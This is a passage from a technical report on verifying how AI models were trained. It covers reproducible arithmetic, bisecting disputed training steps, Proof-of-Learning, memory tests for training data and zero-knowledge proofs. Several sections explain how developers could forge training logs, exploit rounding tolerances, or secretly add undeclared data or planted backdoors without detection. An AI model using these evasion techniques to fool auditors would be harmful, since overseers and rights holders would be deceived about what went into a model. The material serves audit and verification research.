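The running times have different baselines. Arun and colleagues compared RepOps with ordinary 32-bit training, whereas Donaghy and colleagues compared it with highly optimised 16-bit training, which is much faster. Donaghy and colleagues' own 16-bit version was 12.2 times slower than ordinary PyTorch on one server, so they trained OPEN-1B mostly with 8-bit integers. Rhyner and colleagues report the most convincing match, since it covered all the weights and the optimiser's stored averages on chips from two manufacturers. But their test ran for only 200 steps, or about 820,000 tokens, and a full training run may expose problems that it didn't.

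The developer also has to use these methods from the start. An auditor can't use RepOps to match a run the developer did in ordinary PyTorch, so both the original training and the audit run slower.

### Finding the first disputed step

If the auditor's digest differs from the developer's, a customer or judge has to decide who is right without repeating 500,000 steps. Protocols from Srivastava and colleagues and from Arun and colleagues narrow the dispute to one step. Each party commits to digests of its weights at many points in the run. If the digests match at the start and differ at the end, they must first differ at some step in between. A binary search halves the disputed stretch each round and finds this step in 19 rounds. Under the rules Srivastava and colleagues propose, a developer that refuses to reveal a digest in time fails the audit.

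Hashing the weights after every step would be slow. Arun and colleagues measured about 15 seconds per step on a laptop-class processor for an 8-billion-parameter model and its optimiser's averages, so their method starts with widely spaced checkpoints. Suppose the two parties hash every 5,000 steps, and their hashes match up to step 310,000 but differ at step 315,000. They repeat those 5,000 steps, hashing every 50 steps, and then repeat the disputed 50, hashing after each one. They find that their hashes first differ after step 312,407.

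The referee computes step 312,407 from the agreed weights, the declared batch and the declared code. If the developer secretly used a batch of answers from a competitor's model at that step, the referee's digest will match the auditor's, and the developer loses the dispute.

With 100 checkpoints at each level, the parties repeat only about 1 per cent of the training to settle the dispute, but storing the checkpoints for an 8-billion-parameter model takes a few terabytes. With 20 checkpoints, storage falls to a few hundred gigabytes, but the parties repeat over 5 per cent of the training.

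Arun and colleagues also narrow the dispute within the step. The parties hash the inputs and outputs of every operation, and the referee looks for the first operation where their hashes differ. If the parties started from the same inputs but got different outputs, the referee recomputes that operation, which may be a single matrix multiplication. If they disagree about an input, such as a weight, the referee asks for a proof that it belongs to the checkpoint they both accepted. This reduces the referee's computation and communication by about two orders of magnitude compared with repeating the whole step.

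The protocol saves work for the referee, but someone still has to repeat the entire run to discover a dispute. For the invented model, that means using 128 accelerators for 19 days, or about 58,000 accelerator-hours, which would cost about $117,000 at an assumed price of $2 per accelerator-hour. The smallest slowdown Donaghy and colleagues measured, 5.2 times, would raise the cost to about $600,000. The guarantee also depends on at least one participant being honest. If the developer and all the auditors collude, they report the same false digest, so no dispute reaches the referee.

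### Repeating an open model's training

Some developers publish the training data and recipe along with the weights. Donaghy and colleagues name OLMo 3, Apertus, Marin and Pythia as examples. Outsiders can then search the data, test the model and train a similar one. Donaghy and colleagues tested a public checkpoint of an earlier OLMo model, OLMo 2 1B, saved after 4 trillion tokens of training. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, they got exactly the published score of 26.9.

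Repeating the training takes much more computation. On 48 of NVIDIA's H100 GPUs, Donaghy and colleagues' similar-sized model processed about 1.1 million tokens per second in ordinary PyTorch. At that speed, 4 trillion tokens would take about 41 days. The new weights would probably differ from the published ones, and the outsider couldn't tell whether rounding or a small undeclared dataset caused the difference.

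An outsider with the same hardware and software could match a training run in which every operation was deterministic, though few outsiders could assemble an identical cluster. Donaghy and colleagues' conclusion that existing open models aren't fully reproducible is therefore somewhat too strong as a general rule.

OPEN-1B is meant to remove this obstacle. Gensyn has released the complete pretraining dataset, the training code, a checkpoint for every 100 steps and a program for replaying steps on a single computer. The training seed (42) and the dataset determine the order of the documents, regardless of how many GPUs are used. The replay program processes each GPU's share of a batch in turn and adds the results in the same order as the cluster did. An auditor can then compare the result with the published digest for that step.

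A typical step took 28 seconds on the cluster's 48 H100s, so a single H100 would need roughly 22 minutes. It would need about 37 hours to replay the 100 steps between two checkpoints, and more than three and a half years to replay all 80,957 steps. Gensyn therefore wants many auditors to share the job. About 810 auditors with one H100 each could cover the entire run in a few days, as long as each auditor's replay ends at the checkpoint where the next one begins.

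Gensyn's run stopped and restarted several times, and after each restart the engineers compared the digests of repeated steps with the earlier ones. Gensyn's report gives no results from outside auditors, and Rhyner and colleagues point out that it doesn't describe a replay on a different number of devices. The report also describes RepOps as proprietary. If every auditor uses Gensyn's software, an error or backdoor in it could affect them all, which is the lack of independence that SLSA warns about. A second implementation of the same arithmetic by another organisation would make a match more convincing.

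The slowdown also affected the model's quality. It was part of the reason Gensyn trained OPEN-1B on a tenth as many tokens as OLMo 2 1B. OPEN-1B averaged 25.4 on a set of standard tests, compared with 31.9 for OLMo 2 1B.

### What an exact match establishes

Suppose an auditor generates the invented model's starting weights from the published seed, trains on corpus-v3 with the declared code and settings, and obtains the digest 9c41e0... The match shows that these inputs can produce these weights. The developer could in theory have used different inputs, but finding others that produce exactly the same 14 gigabytes looks far harder than training honestly.

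An exact match is strong evidence for most of the developer's claims about the run. The dataset and code are the declared ones, and the auditor doesn't need to search for undeclared data, because training on the declared data reproduces every bit of the weights. The starting weights were also random, as claimed, provided the code that expands the seed is an ordinary random-number generator, since a seed of a few digits is too short to encode an earlier model. The auditor also learns how much computation the declared run takes, though not how much the developer spent on runs it discarded.

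A match doesn't show that "nothing else" is true in its broader senses, which also cover trial runs and text in corpus-v3 that another model wrote. The developer may also have trained with many seeds and released the model it preferred.

A match also doesn't show that the data are labelled correctly. The auditor would still have to search corpus-v3 for medical records. Similarly, Gensyn limited OPEN-1B's code data to files with permissive licences. Replaying every step could confirm that training used those files, but not that their licence labels are correct.

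Donaghy and colleagues say that their method can detect backdoors planted with undisclosed data. That is plausible, because the extra data would change the digests. But an attacker could also plant harmful documents in one of the public datasets before Gensyn downloads it, and the replay would still match. Research that Sharif cites suggests that 250 documents are enough for a backdoor. If so, an auditor would have to find those 250 among OPEN-1B's 332 million.

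## Can training records be checked without repeating the whole run?

An auditor would need 128 accelerators for 19 days to replay all 500,000 training steps of the hypothetical 7-billion-parameter model. With the developer's training transcript, the auditor can instead repeat just a few of the run's 500 segments, which are separated by checkpoints saved every 1,000 steps. For each segment, the auditor loads the starting checkpoint, trains on the batches listed in the transcript, and compares the result with the next checkpoint. Each segment takes about 117 accelerator-hours, which costs roughly $230 at $2 per hour.

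But the developer wrote the transcript and may have made up parts of it. Whether an auditor can detect this by repeating a few segments depends on how the auditor picks them and how closely the results have to match.

### What Proof-of-Learning records

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed this kind of check mainly to settle who owns a model. If a thief copies the weights and claims to have trained them, the real owner can produce a log of the training, while the thief would have to forge one.

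The log contains the weights at every k-th step, a list of the training examples in each batch, hashes of those examples, and settings such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each update. The owner encrypts the log for the verifier, signs it and publishes it with a timestamp, so that nobody can copy it and claim to have had it first. An owner with private data can withhold the examples until the verifier asks for particular batches. The hashes prevent the owner from substituting other examples.

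The verifier first checks the starting weights. For each pass through the data, it then measures how far the weights moved between neighbouring checkpoints and selects the Q largest moves. It repeats the k steps of each selected move and accepts the result if

d(W′ₜ₊ₖ, Wₜ₊ₖ) ≤ δ

Here W′ₜ₊ₖ stands for the weights the verifier computed, Wₜ₊ₖ for the weights in the log, d for a measure of distance and δ for the largest acceptable difference. The check needs this tolerance because rounding makes the weights differ even when the training is repeated honestly. A suitable δ is larger than these rounding differences but smaller than the distance between two independently trained models.

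Jia and colleagues compared the error from repeating training with the distance between independently trained models. They trained two image-recognition networks, ResNet-20 and ResNet-50, for 78,000 steps each on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which each contain 50,000 small training images. On CIFAR-10, the result of repeating a single step differed from the original by 0.001 times the distance between independent models. Repeating the whole run produced a difference of 0.955 times that distance, even with the same starting weights and batches. Using PyTorch's deterministic operations only reduced this to 0.569. Short stretches are therefore much easier to check than whole runs. Saving a checkpoint once per pass through the data, or every 390 steps, was still frequent enough, and many developers already do that.

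### Why forging was supposed to be expensive

A thief knows the final weights but not the path that led to them. He could try to work backwards by finding weights that a single training step would turn into the stolen ones, repeating this until he reaches weights that look random. Jia and colleagues argued that each backward step needs at least one gradient calculation, which is the main computation in an ordinary training step. When they reversed 50 steps, the resulting weights also failed their test for randomness.

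The thief could instead train a new model briefly and then jump to the stolen weights. In the experiments, the jump was about as large as the distance between unrelated models, so a verifier who checked the steps where the weights changed most would find it. A verifier who checked 200 random steps out of 78,000 would find it only once in 390 attempts.

The paper's evidence is weaker than its abstract's claim that forging a log takes at least as much work as training. The researchers only conjecture how much work it takes to work backwards, and the conjecture covers only one family of numerical methods. They also point out that a forger who knows Q could arrange for the verifier to check only genuine moves.

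### How researchers forged the logs

Later in 2021, Zhang, Liu and colleagues, in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, produced false logs that passed the check and took less time than honest training. They altered training images, too slightly for a person to notice, so that the images appeared to produce the steps in the log. This worked on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and part of ImageNet, a larger image collection. On CIFAR-10, the shortest forged log that passed under every measure of distance had about 1,000 steps. By the paper's formula, forging a log of that length takes about 40 per cent of the gradient calculations of honest training.

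The attack relies on the verifier not knowing the dataset in advance. If the invented developer had published the digest of corpus-v3 before training, it couldn't have altered the documents afterwards to fit a false log.

In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022), Fang, Jia and colleagues, who include several members of the original team, agreed that forging was possible but criticised Zhang's group for letting the forger choose the interval between checkpoints, which the verifier should set. Zhang's attack stopped working on CIFAR-100 when they made the interval ten times shorter. The more serious problem they found was that their own forgeries passed at any interval, even when the verifier recomputed every recorded move. Each false move took less computation than running the model once on a single batch and required no training.

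The forgeries succeed because the verifier has to tolerate rounding differences. Suppose an honest segment moves the weights by 50 units and rounding can cause a difference of up to 1 unit, so the verifier sets its tolerance, δ, to 1. If a forged log records a move of only 0.4 units and the verifier's own move is equally short, the two results are at most 0.8 units apart, and the check passes even if the moves point in opposite directions. The verifier could reduce δ, but would then reject honest logs as well.

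A better check compares the error with the length of the move. If g is the move in the log and g′ is the verifier's, Fang and colleagues suggest requiring

‖g − g′‖ < α × min(‖g‖, ‖g′‖)

The double bars mean length, and α sets how strict the check is. With α = 1, this rule stopped every attack known at the time. The researchers couldn't prove that it would stop every other attack, because nobody has a precise model of how rounding affects training.

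They also showed how a forger can exploit the rule of checking the largest moves. When the verifier checked five moves per pass, the forger could always ensure that it checked only genuine ones. They concluded that proving the method secure would require a better understanding of how neural networks learn. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still lists scaling the method to large models and making it robust against forgers as unsolved problems.

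If the developer makes training exactly repeatable, for example with RepOps, the tolerance δ can be zero. A false segment then fails whenever the auditor checks it, but the auditor still has to find it.

### From proof of effort to proof of data

Proof-of-Learning is aimed at a thief who wants to avoid the cost of training. A developer who lies about its data has usually paid for a real training run and may be willing to pay more to hide what went into it. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, therefore define a stricter goal, Proof-of-Training-Data. Let D* be the data that the developer used, in order, and D the data it declares. A valid protocol must do two things:

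- If D = D*, the verifier accepts the honest transcript with high probability.
- If D ≠ D*, the verifier rejects, with high probability, any transcript that the developer could feasibly compute.

The second condition applies even if forging a record takes more computation than training. Choi and colleagues say their own protocol doesn't meet this definition. They offer practical tests, and they expect any method that uses little computation to miss differences of only a few examples between datasets.

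Their protocol makes the developer commit to a random seed that depends on the data. Before training, the developer hashes every document, d₁ to dₐ, and then hashes the list of results together with a number r:

s = H(H(d₁) ‖ H(d₂) ‖ … ‖ H(dₐ) ‖ r)

The developer chooses r, a 32-bit number, so that it can run several experiments on the same data. Public generators turn the seed s into the starting weights and the data order. If the developer changes one character in one document, it gets entirely different starting weights and a different order. It can't train on D* and later present D as the dataset, because D would have required another run. It also can't design documents to push the weights in a chosen direction at a particular step, because it has to fix all the documents before it knows what the weights will be at that step.

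### A test based on recent memory

The verifier also needs to know whether the checkpoints came from the declared data. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud use the fact that a model briefly overfits to recent training data. It predicts text that it has just trained on somewhat better than similar text it hasn't seen, and this advantage fades as training continues. For a document d and a checkpoint W, they measure it as

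M(d, W) = average loss on held-out documents − loss on d

Loss measures how badly the model predicts a text. The seed determines which documents the developer must keep out of training for this comparison. If the transcript is true, M should rise sharply at the checkpoint right after the segment that contained d.

Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2 (124 million parameters) for 18,000 steps on about 8.8 billion tokens of web text, saving a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. They also examined public checkpoints of three Pythia models (70 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters), whose developers had published the exact order of the training data. On average, M was highest where the segment and the checkpoint matched. The effect was clearer in larger models, and a sample of 1 per cent of the data, sometimes 0.1 per cent, was enough to detect it. It weakened towards the end of training and had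 almost disappeared by the last 18 checkpoints of the smallest Pythia model, but it was still clear in the largest.

The test is cheap because the verifier only has to run the model on samples. It calculates losses for four sets of documents, each 1 per cent of the size of the training data, and calculating a loss takes about a third of the computation of training on the same text:

4 × 1% × 1/3 ≈ 1.3%

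For the invented model, this comes to about 780 accelerator-hours. The figure doesn't include the segments that the verifier retrains.

A variation of the test detects missing data. The verifier looks for documents whose M rose unusually little, for instance by less than a threshold that 10 per cent of the held-out documents fall below. If 5 per cent of the documents in a segment fall below it, the ratio of the segment's share to the held-out share is 0.5, so the developer left out at most about half the segment. If nearly all the segment's documents were in training, the ratio should be close to zero.

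When a segment looks suspicious, the verifier retrains it and compares the resulting weights with the ones the developer reported. Choi and colleagues divide the difference by the average size of the two weight changes over the segment, so the very small changes that defeated Proof-of-Learning no longer pass automatically. The verifier also retrains some random segments, in case the developer added data to every segment and none stands out.

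### Which false transcripts the tests catch

The table shows the attacks that Choi and colleagues simulated.

| False transcript | Cases tested | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| The start of one run joined to the end of another | GPT-2, joined after the ninth checkpoint | A very large move, and no memory of the earlier segments |
| Invented checkpoints that break up the large move | GPT-2 and the largest Pythia model | The memory test, using 1 per cent of the data for GPT-2 |
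| Undeclared data in one segment | GPT-2 with 50 per cent more web text or 5 per cent more computer code; the smallest Pythia model with 3 per cent more text | Retraining, with an unusually large move as a clue |
| Declared data left out | GPT-2 without 5, 50 or 95 per cent of the declared data | The memory test, with retraining to confirm |

These results are encouraging, but the researchers present them as plots, without detection or false-alarm rates. The experiments cover only joined runs and invented checkpoints, although according to the abstract the methods catch all known attacks on Proof-of-Learning. For attacks that use specially chosen starting weights or altered data, the researchers rely on the argument about the seed.

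The experiments don't establish how small an addition or omission must be for the tests to miss it. The smallest addition they included was about 3 per cent of a segment (one part in 32), and the smallest omission was 5 per cent, which for GPT-2 is about 25 million tokens. The estimate of missing data was also too loose on the smallest Pythia model, even when nothing was missing.

Undeclared data is the hardest to detect because the verifier can't test the model's memory of documents it doesn't know about. The memory test detected none of the additions to GPT-2, so the verifier could catch them only by retraining the right segment. Choi and colleagues say that a developer could add a modest amount of data to a few segments without being caught, and that their method therefore can't detect copyright violations or planted backdoors. In the invented run, a segment contains 4 billion tokens.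 A novel of 130,000 tokens would be 0.003 per cent of it, about a thousand times less than the smallest addition they tested.

The protocol also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from attempts it generates during training, because the developer can't hash this data in advance. Small direct edits to the weights could also go unnoticed, and a developer might hide a large change by secretly lowering the learning rate. The researchers didn't test whether combining several attacks could get past all the checks.

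Later proposals take up some of these problems. *Training Witnesses* (2026) claims to show, with formal guarantees, that training did not use particular data, as well as that it did use other data. If the guarantees hold up for large models, they would help with the claims that memory tests handle worst. *OVIG* (2026) compares gradients and sets the acceptable difference by experiment. This may work well against the attacks its designers tried, but a forger might still be able to fit other false steps within that limit. *SciCheck* (2026) adapts spot-checks to scientific work, where researchers often can't fix the training procedure in advance. It adds a "judge model" that a single verifying scientist uses to examine the whole run afterwards.

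### Logs that explain the same weights with other data

Suppose an author runs a membership inference test on a model and concludes that it was trained on her novel. The developer responds with a training log that leads to the same weights but doesn't include the novel. If the log passes verification, the developer appears to have refuted her. Choi and colleagues report that Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri forged logs that supported false claims about the training set, though only for small neural networks.

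How hard it is to forge a training log depends mainly on how much error the check tolerates. Zhang's group tried to alter a single batch so that training on it would produce chosen weights. On CIFAR-10, after a similar amount of computing time, the error was about eight times that of an honest log. Fang and colleagues couldn't get this attack to work either. They attribute this to a CIFAR-10 image having only 3,072 values, all whole numbers, while ResNet-20 has about 270,000 weights to control. That explanation is incomplete, because a batch of 128 images has more values than the network has weights, but the restriction to whole numbers still limits the forger.

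A rough count suggests that exact forgery would be extremely difficult for a language model. At about 17 bits per token, a batch of 4 million tokens holds 68 million bits, while 7 billion weights at 16 bits each hold 112 billion. There are vastly more possible sets of weights than possible batches, so a second batch with exactly the same effect probably doesn't exist, apart from trivial changes. This isn't a proof, because training doesn't spread its results evenly over all possible weights.

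If a checker accepts small differences between the recorded and recomputed weights, a forger needs only a near match. A passage of 2,000 tokens makes up 0.05 per cent of a batch of 4 million tokens, and replacing it in the log with a similar passage may change the recomputed weights by less than rounding does.

Choi and colleagues argue that their seed rule prevents such forgeries, because a changed dataset would require different starting weights and a different data order. That is right if the developer invents the other dataset after training. But a developer who plans ahead could calculate the seed from a list without the novel, then secretly insert passages from it during training. The seed would be correct, and the verifier would again have to detect a very small addition.

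### How many segments to check

If a fraction f of the segments is false and the auditor checks k segments, chosen independently at random, the probability of picking at least one false segment is

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

In the invented run, f would be 1 per cent if the developer hid undeclared data in five of the 500 segments. The auditor would then have a 63 per cent chance of drawing at least one of those five in 100 checks, and a 95 per cent chance in 300. The formula allows the auditor to draw the same segment twice. Without repeats, the probabilities rise to 67 and 99 per cent.

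Checking 300 of 500 segments means repeating 60 per cent of the run, which costs about $70,000. Shorter segments reduce the cost, because the formula depends on how many segments are checked, not how long they are. With a checkpoint every 10 steps, the run would have 50,000 segments, and 300 checks would repeat only 0.6 per cent of it. However, the developer would have to store 700 terabytes of weights instead of 7.

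The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognises every false segment it checks. If it recognises only half of them, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − f/2)ᵏ, and the probabilities fall to 39 per cent for 100 checks and 78 per cent for 300. If the false training always stays within the tolerance, no number of checks will detect it.

The developer must not be able to predict which segments the auditor will check. It should hand over digests of all its checkpoints before the auditor randomly selects the segments, or it could repair the chosen ones. Random checks are much less likely to catch a single false segment than widespread cheating, which is a reason to combine them with a search for unusually large changes between checkpoints.

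An auditor can deter a lie without being nearly certain to catch it. In the earlier example of a false "no medical records" claim, the developer expects to lose more than it gains by lying once the probability of exposure exceeds 5 per cent. If the developer has falsified just one segment, and the auditor would recognise it as false on checking it, checking 26 different segments is enough to reach that level. This would cost about $6,000.

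### Was the first checkpoint random?

Random checks would rarely include the first segment, but the claim that training began from random weights depends on it. In Proof-of-Learning, the verifier uses a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare the starting weights in each layer with the distribution the developer claims to have drawn them from. Jia and colleagues found that the test rejected the weights after an average of seven training steps on CIFAR-10 and after a single step on CIFAR-100, when the networks were still hardly better than guessing.

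But the test checks only which values occur among the starting weights, not where each value is placed. Zhang and colleagues exploited this by choosing starting weights that had the right distribution but were closer to the target model than random weights would be.

With the seed rule, the verifier generates the starting weights from the seed and compares them with the first checkpoint, so it doesn't need a statistical test. A developer could still try many values of r to find a random start that leads to a model it already has. Choi and colleagues argue informally that this is practically impossible for large networks. Swapping units within a layer doesn't change what the network does, so training can end at any of a huge number of equivalent sets of weights, and a random start is very unlikely to lead to a particular one. They acknowledge that the argument depends on these sets of weights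 being far apart, which isn't true of every network. Experiments by Fang and colleagues provide some support. ResNet-20 models trained from different random starts ended up a distance of about 71 apart, more than the length of the weight vectors themselves, which was about 55.

The auditor still has to check the rest of the run for signs that the developer switched to an existing model's weights partway through, or invented checkpoints to disguise the switch. If the developer openly starts from an existing model, Jia and colleagues require a separate proof for that model, and so on back to random weights. Each added proof makes it more likely that an honest chain will fail. If each honest proof has a 95 per cent chance of passing, a chain of three has an 86 per cent chance.

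### What the auditor gets to see

A complete transcript of the invented run would contain 7 terabytes of weights and 8 terabytes of text. Sharing it would require a company that keeps its model private to hand over its product, the data behind it and a detailed record of how to make it. The corpus may also contain personal information or licensed text that the company isn't allowed to pass on.

Checking fewer segments means the developer reveals less. For the 26 checks, the developer would hand over about 5 per cent of the corpus and at most 52 checkpoints. Sampling reveals more when training makes several passes over the data, because each pass shuffles the examples again. In the CIFAR experiments, checking one step in each of 200 passes would reveal about 40 per cent of the images, according to a formula from Jia and colleagues. They suggest that cryptographic methods could keep the data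 hidden but would require more computation.

The seed rule creates another leak. To confirm the seed, the auditor needs the hash of every document, and anyone with these hashes can test whether a particular file is on the list. An author might welcome this, though the test works only if her file matches the listed one character for character. Choi and colleagues suggest arranging the hashes in a Merkle tree so that the developer can reveal only the parts the auditor needs.

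They also suggest running the checks on an isolated cluster that both sides trust. The auditor would receive only hashes, and the weights and data would never leave the cluster. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes a similar arrangement for governments, in which the operator gives the transcript to a mutually trusted data centre that repeats parts of the run. It also describes chips that occasionally save a snapshot of their memory during training, ideally with a signature. The auditor could then compare the transcript with records made during the run rather than written by the developer afterwards.

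The trusted cluster would need hardware that can reproduce the developer's segments closely enough. Choi and colleagues propose that a developer using rare or proprietary processors retrain a disputed segment itself and save checkpoints at shorter intervals. The auditor could then pick one of the shorter stretches and repeat the request until the stretch is short enough to rerun on the hardware it has.

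## Can cryptography prove that training was carried out as claimed?

An auditor who repeats a few segments of a run has to see the weights and data for those segments, and can only infer that the rest are genuine. A zero-knowledge proof could solve both problems. The developer would publish a proof that it computed every training step correctly, and anyone could check it without seeing the weights or the data. The obstacle is the computation needed to produce the proof. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, call a proof of the full training process "prohibitively expensive" for large language models.

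### How a developer proves a training step

The developer first commits to the dataset and the starting weights, so that it can't change them later. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) presents ZkAudit, a system in which the developer publishes a sorted list of commitments, one for each training example. A public source of random numbers then determines the order in which training uses the examples.

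Next, the developer writes the training step as equations. Proof systems calculate with whole numbers below a very large prime, so the developer multiplies every value by a fixed scale, such as 2¹⁵, and rounds the result. The value 0.1 becomes 3,277. Additions and multiplications are then easy to express, but division takes a trick. To show that b is a divided by c, rounded to the nearest whole number, the developer supplies a remainder r for which

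2a + c = 2c × b + r, with 0 ≤ r < 2c

For 7 divided by 3, b is 2 and r is 5. For functions such as exponentials, the developer shows that each input-output pair appears in a public table.

Checking all these equations one by one would take a verifier at least as long as the training and would reveal the data, so the proof system represents each side of an equation as a polynomial. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at very few points, so if the two sides agree at a point drawn at random from about 2²⁵⁴ possibilities, they are almost certainly identical. The developer can prove a committed polynomial's value at that point without revealing the rest of the polynomial. Usually a hash of the developer's earlier messages determines the point, so the developer can't choose a convenient one and the verifier doesn't have to be online.

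The proof of each training step includes commitments to the weights before and after that step. The commitment to the weights after one step must match the commitment to the weights before the next. The developer can then combine the proofs in pairs by proving that both proofs in each pair are valid, and repeat this with the resulting proofs until one short proof covers the whole run.

### What the proof states

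For the invented 7-billion-parameter model, the public values would be a commitment c_D to corpus-v3, a commitment c_W to the final weights, and the training algorithm A with all its settings. The developer would prove this statement:

There exist a dataset D, a seed s and weights W such that Com(D) = c_D, Com(W) = c_W and A(D, s) = W.

Com is the function that computes a commitment. Read literally, "there exist" is too weak, because if the commitment is a short hash, many datasets share it, though nobody can find two of them. The proof systems used here therefore establish the stronger claim that whoever made the proof knows a suitable D, s and W.

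Like an exact replay of the run, the proof supports both completeness claims, provided that A generates the starting weights from a short seed.

An insurer that downloads the model still has to connect the proof to its file. Proof systems handle SHA-256 slowly, so researchers prefer other commitments. The insurer would have to take the file with the digest 9c41e0... and compute the commitment c_W itself. That file must also contain the scaled whole numbers from the proven run. If the developer releases ordinary floating-point weights instead, the proof doesn't cover the released file. The developer has to plan for a proof before training, because these systems can't prove a run already completed in ordinary arithmetic. Someone also has to check that the equations express algorithm A, just as someone must review the training code in a trusted execution environment (TEE).

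### From 1,000 parameters to billions

Liang and colleagues credit Garg, Goel and colleagues with the first practical proofs of training, produced in 2023 for logistic regression, a simple statistical model. *zkDL* (2023) reported proofs for a small neural network. In 2024, Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues introduced Kaizen, which they tested on VGG-11, an image-recognition network.

Work on language models has concentrated on LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small additional matrices called adapters. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proved single LoRA steps for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reports proofs of complete LoRA runs.

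The table's figures for Garg's group and Kaizen come from Liang and colleagues' comparison. Proving times exclude the time spent on commitments where the researchers measured it separately.

| Work | Model | What the proof covers | Proving time | Checking time | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues, 2023 | Logistic regression, 1,000 parameters | Training | 10 minutes | 30 s | 350 MB |
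| *zkDL* | 8-layer network, 10 million | One step, 64 examples | Under 1 s | – | – |
| Kaizen, 2024 | VGG-11, 10.1 million | One step | 15 minutes | 0.13 s | 1.63 MB |
| Waiwitlikhit and colleagues | MobileNet v2, 3.5 million | One step, one image | 48–328 s | 0.01 s | 9 kB |
| Liao and colleagues | Adapters for 3 to 13 billion | One step, one example | 122–249 s | 1.9–3.7 s | 136–233 MB of commitments |
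| Akgül and colleagues | Adapters for an unnamed model | One step | 17–31 s | 0.008 s | 0.22 MB |
| Akgül and colleagues | The same | Whole run | – | 0.18 s | 4.1 MB |
| Liang and colleagues | 1.1 to 1.5 billion | One evaluation, no training | 41–59 s | Under 0.5 s | 17–20 MiB |

Parameter counts explain only part of the differences. The networks in *zkDL* and Kaizen are about the same size, but Kaizen took at least 800 times as long per step. One likely reason is that VGG-11 applies each filter at many positions in an image, so it does far more arithmetic per parameter. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues point out that neither system implements softmax, the function that turns a model's scores into probabilities. Language models use softmax in every layer, and it took up more than half of the proving time in Liang and colleagues' measurements.

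*zkLLMPoT*, the newest result in the table, proves how well a finished model predicts texts chosen by an auditor. It doesn't prove any training, despite the "proof of training" in its name. The developer commits to the model's weights before the auditor chooses the texts, which prevents the developer from tuning the model to the test. But two models with quite different training histories could get the same score, and Liang and colleagues warn against reading the certificate as a guarantee of provenance. They calculated their times by adding up measurements of individual operations on synthetic numbers, so a complete proof might take longer.

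### How far is this from the 7-billion-parameter run?

Liao and colleagues' shortest proving time gives a rough idea. On one NVIDIA A100 GPU, proving a LoRA step on a single example took 122 seconds for a 3-billion-parameter model. Suppose that the example had 4,096 tokens and that a step of full training on the 7-billion-parameter model would take no longer. The 2 trillion tokens in corpus-v3 make about 488 million such examples:

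(2 × 10¹² / 4,096) × 122 ≈ 6 × 10¹⁰ seconds

Generating the proof would take about 1,900 years on one GPU, or 15 years on 128 of them, compared with 19 days for the training. At $2 per GPU-hour, it would cost about $33 million, roughly 280 times as much as the training.

The real cost is probably higher. The 122-second figure is for a smaller model, covers only changes to adapters, and excludes commitment time, which exceeded proving time in Liao and colleagues' tests. If the example had only 512 tokens, the cost would rise to about $265 million. But the estimate also assumes that proving time grows in proportion to the number of examples. A prover that handled a large batch at once could share some of the work across examples, since they all use the same weights.

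The waiting time is less of a problem than the cost, because the developer can prove many steps at the same time once training has finished. With 10,000 GPUs, this would take about ten weeks. However, the proofs would have to be combined, and Liao and colleagues' system produces separate ones. They measured a verification time of 2.23 seconds per proof for a 7-billion-parameter model. At that rate, a verifier would need more than 34 years to check 488 million proofs one after another.

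Proving only a random sample of steps, like the 300 stretches of 10 steps in the earlier transcript calculation, would cost about $200,000 under the same assumptions. Unlike an auditor who repeats segments from the transcript, an auditor who checks these proofs wouldn't see any data. Exact arithmetic would also leave no rounding tolerance to exploit.

*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) makes a similar distinction for AI audits in general. It recommends full zero-knowledge proofs for occasional audits in which the parties want to rely on cryptography alone and keep evidence that others can check later. It favors sampling for large continuous streams of work and TEEs for parties willing to trust the hardware.

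### Asking questions about hidden data

A proof of training shows the insurer that the model came from the dataset committed to in c_D, but not what that dataset contains. ZkAudit adds a second stage to address this. In the first stage, the developer proves the training and publishes commitments to the data and the final weights. In the second, a customer or rights holder sends a function F, and the developer computes F(data, weights) and proves that it used the committed data and weights.

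Waiwitlikhit and colleagues tried this on a model they trained to recognise flowers, using 1,020 photographs. For a copyright audit, F extracts features from each photograph and compares them with those of the copyright holder's image. The developer then proves that none of the photographs is too similar. The audit cost $108, or about 10 cents per photograph, and an audit of the dataset's demographics would cost the same. The first stage is less firmly established, because the researchers only estimated what all the proofs would cost. They did carry out the full training in whole-number arithmetic, which reduced accuracy by at most 0.7 percentage points on three image datasets.

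If the documents in corpus-v3 average 1,000 tokens, there are 2 billion of them, and an audit at 10 cents per document would cost $200 million. A simple text filter may need much less computation than comparing images, and a search for exact copies of one novel may need even less.

The proof's usefulness also depends on how well F tests for what the verifier wants to know. A proof that a published filter found no medical records has the same limits as a TEE's report on that filter. A developer who knew the filter in advance could reword the records until they passed. A similarity threshold used to check for an author's novel may likewise be too strict to catch a paraphrase.

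Each answer also reveals something about the data. F could even output the entire dataset, and Waiwitlikhit and colleagues accept that a developer may refuse such a request. Someone therefore has to decide which requests are reasonable.

### A closer look at Verifiable Fine-Tuning

Akgül and colleagues make the most ambitious claims for language models. They conclude that organisations can use verifiable fine-tuning today. They report that the proof for a complete run is 4.1 megabytes and that a laptop can check it in less than a fifth of a second.

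The system proves in zero knowledge that each batch came from the committed dataset, that the developer computed the updates with the declared settings, and that each step started from the result of the previous one. It also proves that training stayed within quotas, such as a maximum number of medical examples.

The proof that training stayed within its data quotas relies on the developer's own statements about the data. Before training, the developer writes a manifest that lists the data's sources and licences and the code that prepared it. Each example also carries labels for its source, licence and category. The system hashes the manifest and the labels, and a registry can record the hashes, which prevents the developer from changing them later. But the proof only counts labels. If the developer labels 5,000 hospital letters "general", the proof is still valid, but it does not count those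 letters towards the medical quota.

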